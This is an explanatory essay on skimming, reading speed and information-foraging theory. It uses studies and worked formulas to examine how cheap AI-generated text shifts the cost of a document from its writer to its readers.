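# Skimming and the reader's cost of low-information text when writing is cheap

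## What is low-information text, and why does cheap writing burden readers?

Skimming is fast, selective reading in which the reader skips words, sentences or whole sections to get the gist of a text. People skim newspapers, contracts and most of their email, usually because they don't have time to read everything. Low-information text gives readers little new and useful information for the time it takes to read. Government departments, advertisers and students trying to reach a word count produced plenty of it long before computers did. Now a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, can turn a one-line request into a long, polished document in seconds, but the people who receive it read no faster than before.

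### Ways of reading a document

The Council of Europe's *CEFR Companion volume*, a guide to the scale European schools use to grade language ability, distinguishes reading for orientation from reading for information and argument. Reading for orientation mostly means skimming or scanning. A reader who skims doesn't yet know what the text contains, and runs "diagonally" through it at speed to decide whether to read all or part of it properly. A reader who scans is looking for something specific, such as a departure time in a bus timetable or one name in a long report, and can ignore everything else.

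Close reading means going through a text sentence by sentence to follow its details and argument. Researchers long treated it as the only kind of reading. In *An Empirical Investigation of the Componentiality of L2 Reading in English* (2000), the language-testing specialists Weir, Yang and Jin complained that their field had theories of careful reading but very little on how people read quickly and selectively for a purpose.

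Document triage is a reader's first quick decision about whether a document is worth reading, and how closely. The name comes from medicine, where staff sort patients by urgency. *Investigating document triage on paper and electronic media* (Buchanan and Loizides, 2007) treats document triage as a critical point in the search for information. Readers usually do this by skimming. *Rapid Document Navigation for Information Triage Support* (Buchanan, 2008) describes readers marking their place with fingers or slips of paper while they compare documents, or parts of one text. Marking a place temporarily takes more effort on a screen.

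The Council of Europe's definition of skimming includes the triage decision. It seems clearer to treat skimming and triage separately, because people also skim documents they have already decided to use, and they sometimes reject a document based on its title or sender without skimming it.

### Information for whom?

Padding is words that a writer could remove without loss to the intended reader. For example, an engineer's report on a bridge might spend a paragraph explaining scour, which is when a river washes away the bed around the bridge's foundations. Another engineer can skip the paragraph, but a town councillor who has to vote on the repair money needs it to follow the rest of the report. Nobody can tell whether the paragraph is padding without knowing who will read it and why. If the councillor comes back a week later wanting only the cost of the repair, the explanation is just more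 text to get past.

Extra detail can even leave a reader worse off. The economist Martin Shubik argued this in a 1971 discussion excerpted in *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971* (Caulfield, 2018). His example was the ordinary shareholder. An auditor would learn a lot from full, detailed accounts, but they do little to protect the shareholder, and a swindler can hide behind financial details and footnotes that the victim doesn't understand.

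Redundancy, the share of a text that repeats what the reader already knows or could predict, is different from padding because it can be useful. The political scientist Karl Deutsch, who took part in the same discussion, thought that organisations need some redundancy because otherwise a single bottleneck can block relevant information. A dosage warning on both the box and the leaflet is redundant, but it helps the patient who has thrown away the box.

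An AI-written document can be easier to read for the person who prompted it than for a colleague. In *I Don’t Want to Read What You Didn’t Write*, the software engineer Breck (2026) points out that the person who wrote the request, set the constraints and supplied the background files already has the context. That person can therefore skim the output and quickly discard whatever is irrelevant or wrong. A colleague has little or none of this context and must consider every line. Breck is reporting on working life, not on an experiment, but the mechanism is plausible and would explain why senders can honestly find a document useful that their colleagues find unreadable.

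Length is a poor guide to how much a text burdens readers. *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (2026), for instance, found that AI rewrites were shorter than the human originals but had higher predicted reading times per word, so AI text is not simply padded human text.

### How fast people read

The standard estimate of adult reading speed is an average of 238 words a minute, well below the 300 that people often cite. It comes from the psychologist Marc Brysbaert, who in 2019 pooled 190 studies conducted between 1901 and 2019, with 17,887 participants in all (Warren, 2019, *Most comprehensive review to date…*, British Psychological Society). He included only adults aged 17 to 60 who were reading for pleasure or comprehension, and left out studies that asked them to memorise the text.

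Average speeds varied widely across studies that used very short passages, from just over 100 words a minute to nearly 400. Longer texts gave results closer to the overall average, so that average is more trustworthy for reports than for single sentences. *A Lingering Question Addressed*, a study comparing reading with listening, cites a recent meta-analysis for a slightly higher range of 240 to 260. A round figure of 250 is therefore reasonable for rough calculations, though readers who go much faster generally understand less.

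Not everyone reads at 250 words a minute. Weir and colleagues report that the higher of two levels in China's 1985 syllabus for university English set targets of 70 words a minute for careful reading and 120 for quick reading with 70% comprehension. A 3,000-word report takes 12 minutes to read at 250 words a minute and about 43 minutes at 70.

### Simon's argument about attention

Herbert Simon's 1971 essay "Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World" explains why a more or less fixed reading speed becomes a problem as the supply of text grows. In a passage that Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) reprints, Simon observes that a world is rich in rabbits only relative to its supply of lettuce, so a rabbit-rich world is short of lettuce. Information similarly consumes the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a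 poverty of attention", and somebody has to decide how to divide up the attention available.

Someone who has time to read three reports and receives ten is short of attention even if all ten are excellent. Low-information text makes the shortage worse because it takes just as long to read and the reader learns less from it.

Simon also wrote that in an information-rich world, "most of the cost of information is the cost ...". He used to suggest that friends calculate what the *New York Times* cost them, including their reading time. The result usually alarmed them, but not enough to cancel their subscriptions, and Simon allowed that the benefits might still outweigh the costs. He offered no measurements. His claim rests on simple multiplication and is strongest for texts with many readers.

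His best illustration is a foreign ministry whose teletype machines fell behind whenever a lot was happening in the world. The ministry replaced them with much faster line printers, which moved the delay from the machines to the officials who read the messages. As Caulfield quotes the story, apparently no one asked whether those officials, including the Foreign Minister, could cope with the larger volume.

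Simon concluded from this that any new computer or department reduces the demand on everyone else's attention only if it takes in more information than it puts out (*Information and Attention* gives the page references). An AI system meets this condition when it condenses 200 pages into one accurate page, but not when an employee uses it to expand a one-line request into 3,000 words and sends the result to the whole team.

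### A worked comparison

Take a 3,000-word report that goes to ten people who read 250 words a minute. Each of them needs 12 minutes, so together they spend two hours. If the writer took six hours over the report, the writer spent three times what the readers did. If an AI system drafts it in five minutes and the sender forwards it unread, the readers spend 24 times what the writer did. In general,

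readers' time ÷ writer's time = (*N* × *W* ÷ *r*) ÷ *T*

where *N* is the number of readers, *W* the number of words, *r* the reading rate and *T* the time the writer spent. Only *T* differs between the two cases.

The ratio of 24 doesn't measure harm. Total human effort fell from eight hours to two hours and five minutes, which is a saving if the AI draft is as good as the handwritten one and the ten people wanted it. Even before AI, a text's readers could together spend more time on it than its writer did. The six-hour report would have reached that point at 30 readers, and any newspaper article passes it easily. The change is that a single reader now spends more time than the writer, twelve minutes compared with five, whereas a reader of the handwritten report would typically have spent a thirtieth of the author's time on it.

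Faster writing burdens readers when people use it to send more text. In the six hours that one report used to take, the sender can now produce 72. If all of them go to the same ten colleagues, each colleague faces more than 14 hours of reading. The colleagues will skim rather than read everything, and part of the burden then comes from what they miss, which the formula leaves out.

A little care also lowers the ratio considerably. A sender who reads the draft once before forwarding it spends 17 minutes instead of five, which reduces the ratio from 24 to about seven. Deleting paragraphs would reduce it further.

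### What the old cost of writing did

The effort of writing limited how much people sent. The economist Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, builds a model of this for scientific papers. An author who writes *n* papers bears a cost of *c*<sub>w</sub>*n*²/2, so that each additional paper is harder than the last. Every paper brings the author a benefit *b*₀ merely by existing (it counts in hiring, for example), and a further benefit *b* if readers use it, which happens with probability *u*. The author does best by writing

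*n* = (*b*₀ + *bu*) ÷ *c*<sub>w</sub>

papers. Halve the cost of writing and, if readers behave as before, output doubles. Because of *b*₀, this is true even of authors whom everybody ignores, which means that readers can't stop the flood just by declining to read.

Readers in the model have a fixed amount of attention. Once it runs short, they can check only a fixed number of papers however many arrive, so the share they check approaches zero as the effort of writing a paper approaches zero. This result is deduced from the model's assumptions, not observed, and it depends mainly on the assumption that checking doesn't get easier too. Kuhle shows that the result reverses if AI reduces the attention needed to check a paper proportionally faster than it reduces the effort needed to write one. At least one institution has acted as though writing is getting easier faster than checking is. In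 October 2025, after a surge of AI-generated submissions, the preprint server arXiv, where scientists post papers before peer review, stopped accepting computer science review articles and position papers that had not passed peer review.

The effort of writing also made writers choose what mattered. In *How I Use AI Without Outsourcing the Thinking*, the entrepreneur Yoskovitz (2026) describes a set of strategy briefs, drafted with AI for a client, that all opened with a section on how to read the document. He explains that people who had to type everything themselves were forced to decide what to include. Now nobody cuts anything, and the reader has to find the important part. He also cites a survey in which 41% of workers said they had received polished AI work with no substance. His explanation probably overstates how selective writers used to be, since some manuals were unreadable then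 too. Still, the time it took to write each page gave writers a reason to stop, and those who no longer spend that time need another reason.

Faster drafting can also give a conscientious writer more versions to choose from. Fourie, in *Writing Is Not Thinking*, starts from the same imbalance as Yoskovitz, that technology reduces the effort of producing text far more than the effort of judging it. He gives the example of an author with forty hours to spend on a paper's argument. If each version takes seven hours to write and one to check, the author can compare five. If drafting takes only one hour, the author can compare twenty. Whether readers benefit depends on the author doing the checking, and slow drafting no longer gives anyone a reason to think hard before producing another version.

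Readers also relied on the effort that writing required. In *It's rude to show AI output to people*, the software engineer Martsinovich calls it "proof-of-thought", because a page of text showed at least that a human had spent time on it. Oxide, a computer company, makes a similar point in its policy on language models. Readers used to presume that the writer had worked harder than they would have to, so when they struggled with a passage, they could assume that the writer understood it and that the struggle was worthwhile. With generated prose, there may be nothing to understand. Oxide generally advises against writing with these models, but it allows for operational documents, such as descriptions of how a system works, because people who consult those want them to be correct and don't much care who wrote them. A human author must still verify the contents.

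The effort that writing used to take was never a fair filter, though. Fourie gives the example of a researcher with good data who writes English slowly and needs three hours for a page that takes a native speaker one. The extra two hours made her work harder to share but gave readers no information about her evidence. The effort required also kept some writing from readers who would have wanted it.

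## What do people understand and remember when they skim?

A reader with ten reports and time for three can try to read every word faster or skip some. Companies have sold speed-reading courses since at least 1959, when Evelyn Wood introduced her Reading Dynamics programme, and now offer apps too. The psychologists Rayner, Schotter and colleagues reviewed decades of reading research in *So Much to Read, So Little Time* (2016) and concluded that people are unlikely to double or triple an ordinary speed of about 250 words a minute without understanding less.

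### Why people can't just read faster

Some speed-reading apps flash words one at a time in the middle of the screen so that readers don't have to move their eyes. This gains little, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Speed Reading Promises Are Too Good to Be True, Scientists Find*, a summary of the review. Eye movements take up at most 10% of reading time, so removing them would only raise a speed of 250 words a minute to about 278. Readers spend most of their time recognising words and working out how they combine into sentences, which a faster display doesn't help with.

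The apps also stop readers from going back over a sentence they haven't understood. Strukelj and Niehorster (2018), in *One page of text*, describe an earlier experiment in which comprehension fell when words were masked after people had read them.

The most effective "speed readers" are skimmers who know the topic well enough to pick out the key points quickly. When researchers test people who seem to read extraordinarily fast, they usually find that these people already know a lot about the subject. Without that knowledge, they often remember little and can't answer substantive questions. An accountant can get through a company's annual report in ten minutes because she knows which pages matter, but she wouldn't have that advantage with a report on coral reefs.

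Fast readers may also miss what a text implies. *The Impact of Reading at Rapid Rates on Inference Generation* (2018) tested typical readers, trained speed readers and people trained to skim. They read passages that invited an inference, then decided whether a string of letters was a real word. Typical readers recognised words related to the inference faster than neutral words, which suggests they had already drawn the inference. For speed readers and skimmers, the paper reports no statistical difference in how quickly they recognised the two kinds of word. That doesn't prove they drew no inferences, but it doesn't support the claim that fast readers understand as much as everyone else.

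### Do skimmers pick out the important parts?

Skimming should work best if skimmers can tell which parts of a text are worth their time. Michael Masson tested this in four experiments published in 1982. *Text Skimming* (Duggan and Payne, 2009) reports that his participants read texts of 400 to 1,000 words at different speeds and then judged whether statements agreed with what they had read. Some statements were about important points, some were about minor ones, and others required an inference.

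Masson scored the answers with *d*′, which measures how well someone can tell true statements from false ones:

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

Here *H* is the share of true statements the person accepts, *F* is the share of false statements they accept, and *z* converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Pure guessing gives a score of 0. Someone who accepts 84% of the true statements and 16% of the false ones scores about 2.

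Faster reading lowered *d*′ by roughly the same amount for every type of statement. If skimmers had been concentrating on the important points, their memory for them should have declined less. Masson also found that after faster reading, people took longer to judge unimportant statements but not important ones. He suggested that they had thought harder about the relevant material even though they hadn't looked at it selectively. Later researchers, using passages of 100 to 500 words, also found that faster reading impaired memory for main points and details about equally.

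Duggan and Payne doubted that this settled the question. A short text may have few parts that are safe to skip, so even a good skimmer would gain little by being selective. They also thought the scores were hard to compare. In Masson's first experiment, people who read stories at normal speed scored about 2.2 on important statements and 1.8 on unimportant ones, so an equal drop in both scores doesn't necessarily mean an equal loss of memory.

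### Skimming everything or reading half

They therefore asked whether a reader with only enough time to read half of a document should skim all of it or read half of it properly.

In each of the four experiments, 32 students from the University of Manchester skimmed one article and read part of another. The articles, on hypnosis and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, came from *Scientific American*. Both were a little over 3,000 words long and filled 11 screens, each with its own heading. The students had just over five minutes per article, so they would have needed to read 600 words a minute to finish. At 250 words a minute, they would have covered about 1,300 words, less than half the article.

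They then judged 54 statements covering the whole article, half of them false. A separate group of 20 students had rated how important the statements were.

The first experiment compared students who skimmed an article with students who read only its first or second half. Skimmers accepted more of the true statements about important ideas (83% versus 67%) without accepting more of the false ones (28% versus 29%). Skimming gave no reliable advantage for unimportant details or inferences. It also didn't help students remember where information appeared, as both groups matched only about a quarter of the statements to the right page.

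The skimmers did better partly because the half-text readers had to answer questions about pages they had never seen. The comparison still seems fair, because anyone who reads half of a report carefully and then runs out of time is in the same position.

In a harder test of skimming, the second experiment compared skimmers with readers who saw only the first or second half of every paragraph, with Xs in place of the rest. Skimmers did not do reliably better than these readers, so the benefit in the first experiment may have come mainly from sampling the whole article rather than from finding its best sentences. Duggan and Payne had also expected the first halves to be more useful than the second, because writers learn to put the main point first, but they found no evidence of this.

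The last two experiments, 3A and 3B, arranged the pages like a website. In 3A, students could only move up and down a hierarchy, so they had to return to the home page to change topic. In 3B, links joined all the pages within a topic and led to the next topic. Skimmers opened about nine of the 11 pages in both experiments, but skimming beat reading half of the topics in 3B and not in 3A.

| Experiment | What the comparison readers saw | *d*′ for important ideas, skimming | *d*′ for important ideas, comparison | Reliable advantage for skimming? |
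|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First or second half of the article | 1.67 | 1.13 | Yes |
| 2 | First half of every paragraph | 1.42 | 1.27 | No |
| 2 | Second half of every paragraph | 1.42 | 1.21 | No |
| 3A | Half of the topics, with few links | 1.19 | 1.22 | No |
| 3B | Half of the topics, with more links | 1.44 | 1.05 | Yes |

Duggan and Payne conclude that awkward navigation spoils skimming. This is plausible, because working out how to reach the next page takes time and attention away from reading. But different students took part in Experiments 3A and 3B, so some of the gap could come from differences between the groups.

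In *Skim reading by satisficing*, Duggan and Payne (2011) reanalysed eye movements from their earlier work and found that readers did direct their attention to the most important information, which improved their memory of the text. This is compatible with their earlier result, since skimmers may be somewhat selective without gaining much more from it than they would from reading half of every paragraph. The reanalysis used data from the same readers, though, so it isn't a replication.

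### The inclination to answer "true"

Skimmers in the first experiment were more inclined than half-text readers to accept statements as true, whether or not they were. For unimportant details, where this was clearest, skimmers accepted 70% of the true statements and 40% of the false ones, while half-text readers accepted 61% and 32%. Skimmers were therefore not noticeably better at telling which statements were true.

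Researchers measure this inclination separately from *d*′, using

*C* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

A negative value means a reader leans towards answering "true". Skimmers averaged between −0.12 and −0.18 on the three types of statement, and half-text readers between 0.06 and 0.10.

On important ideas, skimmers leaned towards answering "true" but accepted no more false statements than half-text readers did. This bias reappeared in Experiment 3A, where skimmers accepted 43% of the false statements about unimportant details and half-text readers accepted 34%, but it was reliable only when students skimmed their second article. In Experiments 2 and 3B, skimmers and the other readers did not differ reliably in this bias.

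Duggan and Payne suggest that skimmers may have an incomplete picture of the text that doesn't match their own sense of what they have read. A skimmer knows roughly what a document covers, so a wrong statement about it can sound familiar. Another possibility is that half-text readers were unusually cautious because they knew they had missed whole pages. This would explain why the bias didn't show up in the second experiment, in which the comparison readers saw part of every paragraph. Both explanations could be partly right.

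### Where skimmers look

The second experiment also used an eye tracker, which produced usable data for 28 of the 32 students. Skimmers spent more time per word on paragraphs near the top of a page, and more on the first half of each paragraph than on the second. They often glanced over the whole page before they started reading. Their first look at a paragraph averaged 3.7 milliseconds per word for the first half and 1.3 for the second, far too little time to read anything.

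Skimmers spent more time on early pages than on late ones in all four experiments. They rarely jumped around when the pages were in a simple sequence. Apart from return visits, 31 of the 32 students in the first experiment took the pages in order. People who were reading only half of the text also generally spent longer on their early pages, probably in part because they ran out of time, so favoring early pages isn't unique to skimming. Duggan and Payne's explanation is that readers leave a passage when they stop learning enough from it.

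Strukelj and Niehorster found a different pattern when people skimmed a single page. Compared with regular reading, skimmers moved their eyes in longer jumps, skipped more words and understood less, but they spread their time evenly down the page. Perhaps people hurry past the bottom of a page mainly when they have more pages to read.

Web designers know the claim that people scan pages in the shape of an F. The Next Web (2015) describes readers looking across the top of the screen, then moving down the left-hand side to find keywords, and reading across again when something interests them. The usability researcher Jakob Nielsen based the pattern on a study of 232 users.

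Duggan and Payne didn't find an F-shaped gaze pattern in their second experiment, but this isn't strong evidence against it, because their equipment couldn't locate a reader's gaze precisely enough to analyse anything smaller than half a paragraph. Their students were also trying to learn an article for a test, while people browsing the web are often only deciding whether a document is worth reading.

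Nielsen's firm, Nielsen Norman Group, has since qualified the claim, stressing that people scan in other patterns too, that the F-shape is bad for readers, and that good design can prevent it. Chapman (2020) notes in *Text scanning patterns* that the firm describes four common patterns, and that people change theirs according to the task, the layout and their previous experience. The F-shape therefore seems to be one response to a certain kind of page, so writers shouldn't assume every reader will follow it.

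### Recent studies of reading strategies

Bai, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured eye movements and comprehension together in *Hierarchical Resource Rationality Explains Human Reading Behavior*. They recruited 39 adults and analysed data from 32. Participants had 30, 60 or 90 seconds to read a short text. They then did arithmetic for 20 seconds, recalled what they could and answered five multiple-choice questions.

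| | 30 seconds | 90 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Reading speed (words a minute) | 192 | 166 |
| Share of words skipped | 39% | 31% |
| Rate of going back to earlier words | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 59% | 83% |
| Free recall score | 0.44 | 0.52 |

When given a third of the time, people read only about 16% faster and coped mostly by skipping more words and rereading less. Their accuracy on specific questions fell much more than their free recall, which fits Duggan and Payne's finding that skimming helps with main ideas but not details.

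Bai and colleagues explain these changes with a simulated reader, a computer program that earns rewards for understanding a text and pays a small cost for each eye movement. Before moving on, the program estimates what the next word *w* will be by combining the letters it can partly see with the words it has just read:

*b*(*w*) ∝ *P*(*w* | letters) × *P*(*w* | context)

When a reader can predict a word almost with certainty, skipping it saves time and loses little information. The program learned to read without eye-tracking data, although the researchers later adjusted a few settings to fit human results. Under time pressure, it skipped more words and went back less often, as people do. With unlimited memory, it read faster and scored better than the participants, which suggests that memory limits how fast people can read with understanding.

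The researchers programmed the simulation to lose some comprehension with each word it skipped under time pressure, so only the human scores are evidence that skipping harms comprehension.

In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) asked 300 people to choose the more helpful chatbot response from each pair they were shown. The responses averaged about 140 words, and the text was blurry until the reader moved the mouse over it, so the mouse's path recorded roughly what each person had read.

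Participants were told to read both responses carefully, but they skipped more words towards the end of a response, especially the one they went on to reject. It isn't clear that this made their choices worse. Pairs of participants who agreed with each other had covered 58% of the words, compared with 57% for pairs who disagreed. But agreement is a weak test of quality here, since participants matched the choice in the original dataset only 59% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

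Revealing text with a mouse is also slower than ordinary reading, and some people in a pilot study complained about it, so participants may have skipped the ends of responses partly out of impatience. The responses came from a dataset published in 2022, and some were very strange. One participant lingered over a claim that mayonnaise is used as a weapon, then chose the response that contained it. Current systems write more smoothly, so readers have fewer such oddities to stop at.

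Eye tracking also shows that people focus on the early part of chatbot responses, though exactly where depends on the layout. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026), users who saw two responses side by side focused on the opening words of the right-hand one. On the left-hand one, they looked more at the end of the first line and the start of the lines below. Users who had only one response to read finished it early and had time to reread it.

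### From magazine articles to machine-written documents

None of these experiments tested how well people remember a long AI-written report after skimming it. The best evidence on long documents comes from Duggan and Payne's students, whose average age was between 20 and 23 and who knew they would be tested immediately afterwards. An office worker may know much more about the subject and care much less, and can email the writer with a question.

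An experiment with 32 participants can easily miss a modest effect. Skimmers in the second experiment scored slightly higher on important ideas than both groups who read half-paragraphs, and a larger study might have shown that the difference was real. *OASST-ETC Dataset* (2025), an eye-tracking study of AI text, was even smaller, with 24 participants. *Déjà Vu?* (2025) draws on a dataset with 360 readers, but they read *Guardian* articles one paragraph at a time and couldn't return to a paragraph once they had moved on to its question. The data are useful for studying how people read sentences, but they provide little evidence of how people find their way through a long document.

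The quality of the texts may matter more than the number of readers. The articles came from a professionally edited magazine, and Duggan and Payne had divided them so that each page covered one subtopic under a suitable heading. They point out that skimming depends on this kind of order, because a passage that begins well has to be more likely than others to contain something important. If the important facts are scattered evenly or at random, a skimmer has no way of choosing between passages.

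An AI-written report could be easier or harder to skim than a magazine article. If it puts its conclusion first and uses accurate headings, it may be easier to skim than many human memos. But if every paragraph opens with an equally confident sentence and the one serious problem appears on page nine, a reader who focuses on beginnings is likely to miss it.

Readers' prior knowledge also affects how much they remember. In older data that Bai and colleagues used to test their simulation, people who knew more about the subject recalled 45% of a text's propositions, compared with 34% for people who knew less. A colleague who lacks the sender's background is therefore likely to remember less of a generated report, and skimming reduces recall further.

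The bias towards answering "true" also does not show that skimmers miss errors in what they read. Duggan and Payne put the false statements in the test, not in the articles, so their results concern how well skimmers remember a reliable text. Someone who skims an AI-written report may need to notice errors in the report itself. Researchers would have to plant errors in long documents and compare people who skim them with people who read every word to find out whether skimmers notice fewer.

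## When does a reader give up on a passage or a document?

To explain why skimmers hurry through later pages, Duggan and Payne proposed that readers leave a passage when they stop learning enough from it. What counts as enough depends on what else there is to read. A report that yields one useful fact a minute is worth continuing if the next report would yield one every ten minutes, but not if it would yield five a minute. Biologists first worked out the arithmetic of this choice for foraging animals, and researchers later applied it to readers.

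### Foraging for information

A bird picking berries finds them more slowly as the bush empties. It should eventually fly to another bush, but it eats nothing on the way. In 1976 the ecologist Eric Charnov worked out the best time to leave, a result known as the marginal value theorem.

Pirolli and Card (1995), two researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, applied this to people in *Information Foraging in Information Access Environments*. They treated a collection of documents as a patch and useful information as the food in it. Pirolli and Card (1999), in *Information foraging*, set out a fuller theory with separate models. The patch model covers how long people stay in a patch, and so explains giving up. The others cover which items people pursue and how they guess an item's value from cues such as the wording of a link.

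In this model, as with padding, what counts as gain depends on the reader's task. The gain also has to slow down to give the reader a reason to leave partway through, as Pirolli and Card show with a list of document titles. If relevant and irrelevant titles are mixed at random, a user finds relevant ones at a steady rate and has no more reason to leave halfway down the list than at the top. If software sorts the list by relevance, the most relevant titles come first, so the user should leave sooner and will find more relevant titles per minute overall. Pirolli and Card suspect that gain slows in most tasks, partly because relevant documents repeat one another.

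### The marginal value theorem

For a reader choosing among similar documents, the theorem says to leave after *t*\* minutes, where

*F*′(*t*\*) = *F*(*t*\*) ÷ (*T* + *t*\*)

*F*(*t*) is the useful information the reader has gained from a document after *t* minutes, and *F*′(*t*) is the rate of gain at that moment. *T* is the time it takes to switch documents, including finding the next one, opening it and working out what it is. The right-hand side, *R*, is therefore the reader's average gain per minute, counting switching time.

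Under this rule, a reader should keep reading as long as the current minute is better than the average minute. A minute worse than the average lowers it, just as a low mark lowers a student's average. Pavlic (2026), in *MVT Explorer*, an interactive version of the marginal value theorem, describes *R*, the average rate of gain, as the opportunity cost of time.

When documents differ, the reader should leave each one when its rate of gain falls to the same *R*, which is now the average gain per document divided by the average time per document, again including switching time. Calcagno, Mailleret and colleagues (2013) show in *How optimal foragers should respond to habitat changes* that some patches are so poor that a forager should leave them on arrival, and that improving one kind of patch shortens the best stay in all the others. A mediocre report therefore loses readers when other reports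 improve, even if its own text stays the same.

### What padding does to the best possible reader

Suppose every document contains 10 units of useful information, and that after *t* minutes a reader has gained

*F*(*t*) = 10(1 − *e*<sup>−*t*/2</sup>)

where *e* is about 2.718. The reader starts by gaining 5 units a minute, and the rate then falls steadily. Switching takes one minute, so *T* = 1. The theorem gives

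5*e*<sup>−*t*/2</sup> = 10(1 − *e*<sup>−*t*/2</sup>) ÷ (1 + *t*)

which simplifies to 3 + *t* = 2*e*<sup>*t*/2</sup>. The solution is about 1.7 minutes, by which time the reader has 58% of the content.

Suppose writers pad every document to twice its length without adding information. The reader then needs twice as long to reach the same point, so *t*/2 becomes *t*/4. If they pad only one document, the reader can still get an average of 2.12 units a minute elsewhere, and leaves when the padded document's rate, 2.5*e*<sup>−*t*/4</sup>, falls to 2.12.

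| | Best time to leave | Share of content gained | Units per minute, including switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every document concise | 1.7 minutes | 58% | 2.12 |
| Every document padded | 2.5 minutes | 47% | 1.33 |
| One padded document among concise ones | 40 seconds | 15% | 0.92 for that document |

When everything is padded, the reader spends longer on each document but gets less from it, and learns about 37% less per hour (about 80 units instead of 127). On a website that counts minutes spent on a page, padding could therefore look like an improvement.

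The writer of the single padded document does worst. The reader spends 40 seconds on it and takes in 15% of its content, although it contains the same amount of information as the others. Leaving then is reasonable, because the reader would learn less from another minute with that document than from an average minute elsewhere.

A reader should also stay longer with a document when the next one takes longer to find. If finding another concise document took five minutes instead of one minute, a reader would do best to stay about 3.3 minutes and gain about 80% of the content. Real readers respond in the same direction. Duggan and Payne cite an earlier experiment of theirs in which people who had to click a button to see a page of instructions read more of it at each visit than people who could always see it.

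### Does it matter how much bad text arrives?

Pirolli and Card use junk mail to illustrate the part of the theory that deals with choosing items. If reading junk mail provides less useful information per minute than the better things a person could be reading, the person should ignore it, however much of it arrives.

*The Rising Entropy of English in the Attention Economy* (Pilgrim, Guo and Hills, 2021) derives the same result for media. A reader should take an item only if its value per unit of reading time is at least as high as the average rate. Adding items above that threshold raises the average and makes the reader choosier, but adding items below it doesn't affect what the reader should take. When there is less worth reading, the average falls and readers accept more, so people stuck on a plane without internet will read things they would ignore at home.

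The junk-mail rule assumes that recognising junk takes no time, which is roughly true of a supermarket leaflet but not of a padded report that looks like a good one. In the worked example, a reader who has to open each document to tell whether it is padded spends the switching minute every time. If half of the documents are padded, the best possible average falls by 19%, from 2.12 units a minute to 1.72. To reach that average, the reader has to stay with each concise document for about 2.1 minutes instead of 1.7. The quantity of low-information text therefore matters when it is hard to recognise without opening it.

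Pilgrim and colleagues also argue that choosier readers push publishers towards denser writing. As evidence, they show that the variety of words in 2,000-word samples of American English rose between about 1900 and 2009 in fiction, non-fiction, news and magazines. Word variety is only a rough measure of information, because a text can use many different words and still contain nothing useful to the reader. The argument also depends on readers being free to go elsewhere, which is true of magazine subscribers but usually not of staff whose manager sends long memos.

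### Reading until a text stops being good enough

Working out *R* exactly would take a reader longer than reading the document. Satisficing is easier. Herbert Simon used the term for accepting the first option that is good enough, such as a decent offer on a house, without waiting to compare every offer. A satisficing reader sets a threshold for the rate of information gain and moves to the next text when the rate drops below it. The threshold need not equal *R*, though Pirolli and Card point out that satisficing often amounts to doing the best one can with limited time and knowledge.

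The alternative to satisficing is sampling, in which the reader looks briefly at every text before choosing which to study. Reader and Payne compared the two strategies in 2007. They gave people four online texts about the human heart and either 7 or 15 minutes, which wasn't enough to read everything thoroughly. Far more readers satisficed than sampled. Readers who already knew more about the heart spent more of their time on the harder texts, which was a sensible way to divide it.

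In a second experiment, Reader and Payne added an outline of each text, and sampling became the most common strategy. The outlines presumably made the texts seem easier to judge in advance, but had no effect on how much people learned.

*Adaptive browsing* (Wilkinson, Reader and Payne, 2012) tested whether readers also respond to time pressure and task difficulty. The texts ranged from a children's book to a medical-school textbook. A menu showed only authors' names and page numbers, so people had to open a text to find out how hard it was. The experimenters stressed that nobody had to read all the texts.

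The first experiment gave people four or eight texts and either 15 minutes or 30 to 45 minutes. Of the 60 people in the analysis, 46 satisficed and four sampled. In the second experiment, 24 people read four texts after learning whether the test questions would be easy or difficult.

| Condition | Share of time on the easiest text | Share of time on the hardest text |
|---|---|---|
| Four texts, 15 minutes | 40% | 11% |
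| Four texts, 30 to 45 minutes | 26% | 17% |
| Eight texts, 15 minutes | 16% | 10% |
| Eight texts, 30 to 45 minutes | 9% | 16% |
| Four texts, easy questions expected | 43% | 9% |
| Four texts, difficult questions expected | 21% | 19% |

(With eight texts, the figures are averages for the two easiest and the two hardest.)

People with less time favoured easier texts, and people expecting difficult questions shifted towards harder ones. The evidence is stronger for the shift away from easy texts, because the differences for hard texts alone weren't reliable with eight texts or in the second experiment. Satisficers in the first experiment showed the same pattern in their first visits alone, before they could go back and compare texts.

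However, Wilkinson and colleagues defined satisficing broadly, counting anyone whose longest visit to each text was their first. Someone who read each text for a while and never went back would qualify, even if they used the clock to decide when to leave. The shift towards easier texts suggests that most people were responding to what they read, but it doesn't show what they were monitoring.

Sampling was also more popular in the second experiment, where nine of the 24 people did it. Six of the nine expected difficult questions, but the difference between the two groups was too small to be reliable. It would make sense for someone who needs a text at the right level to sample first.

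Wilkinson and colleagues call their readers' behaviour adaptive but don't claim it is optimal. In the first experiment, people with at least twice as long to read scored no better afterwards, which may mean the test missed some of what they learned. The experiments therefore give good evidence that readers adjust how they spend their time, but little evidence of how much they gain from this.

### Can readers tell how much they are learning?

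Readers can't count information the way a berry-picker counts berries. Duggan and Payne concede that their account leaves open how readers measure gain, where they set the threshold for giving up, and whether they judge a paragraph, a page or the whole document. Eliassen (2009) similarly asks how an animal could know the average rate of finding food in its habitat, or even its own rate when food turns up at random.

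Foragers may manage with cruder rules. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) describes two from 1970s ecology: leave after a fixed time, or leave after a certain time without finding anything. A third rule is to leave when a time allowance runs out, with each find adding a little to the allowance.

*Discretionary Task Interleaving* (Payne, Duggan and Neth, 2007) studied these decisions with word puzzles, where gain is easy to count. People made words from two sets of letters and could switch between them at any time. They spent more time on the set that yielded more words. But they waited longer after their last word before leaving the poorer set, so they can't have been giving up after a fixed time without finding a word.

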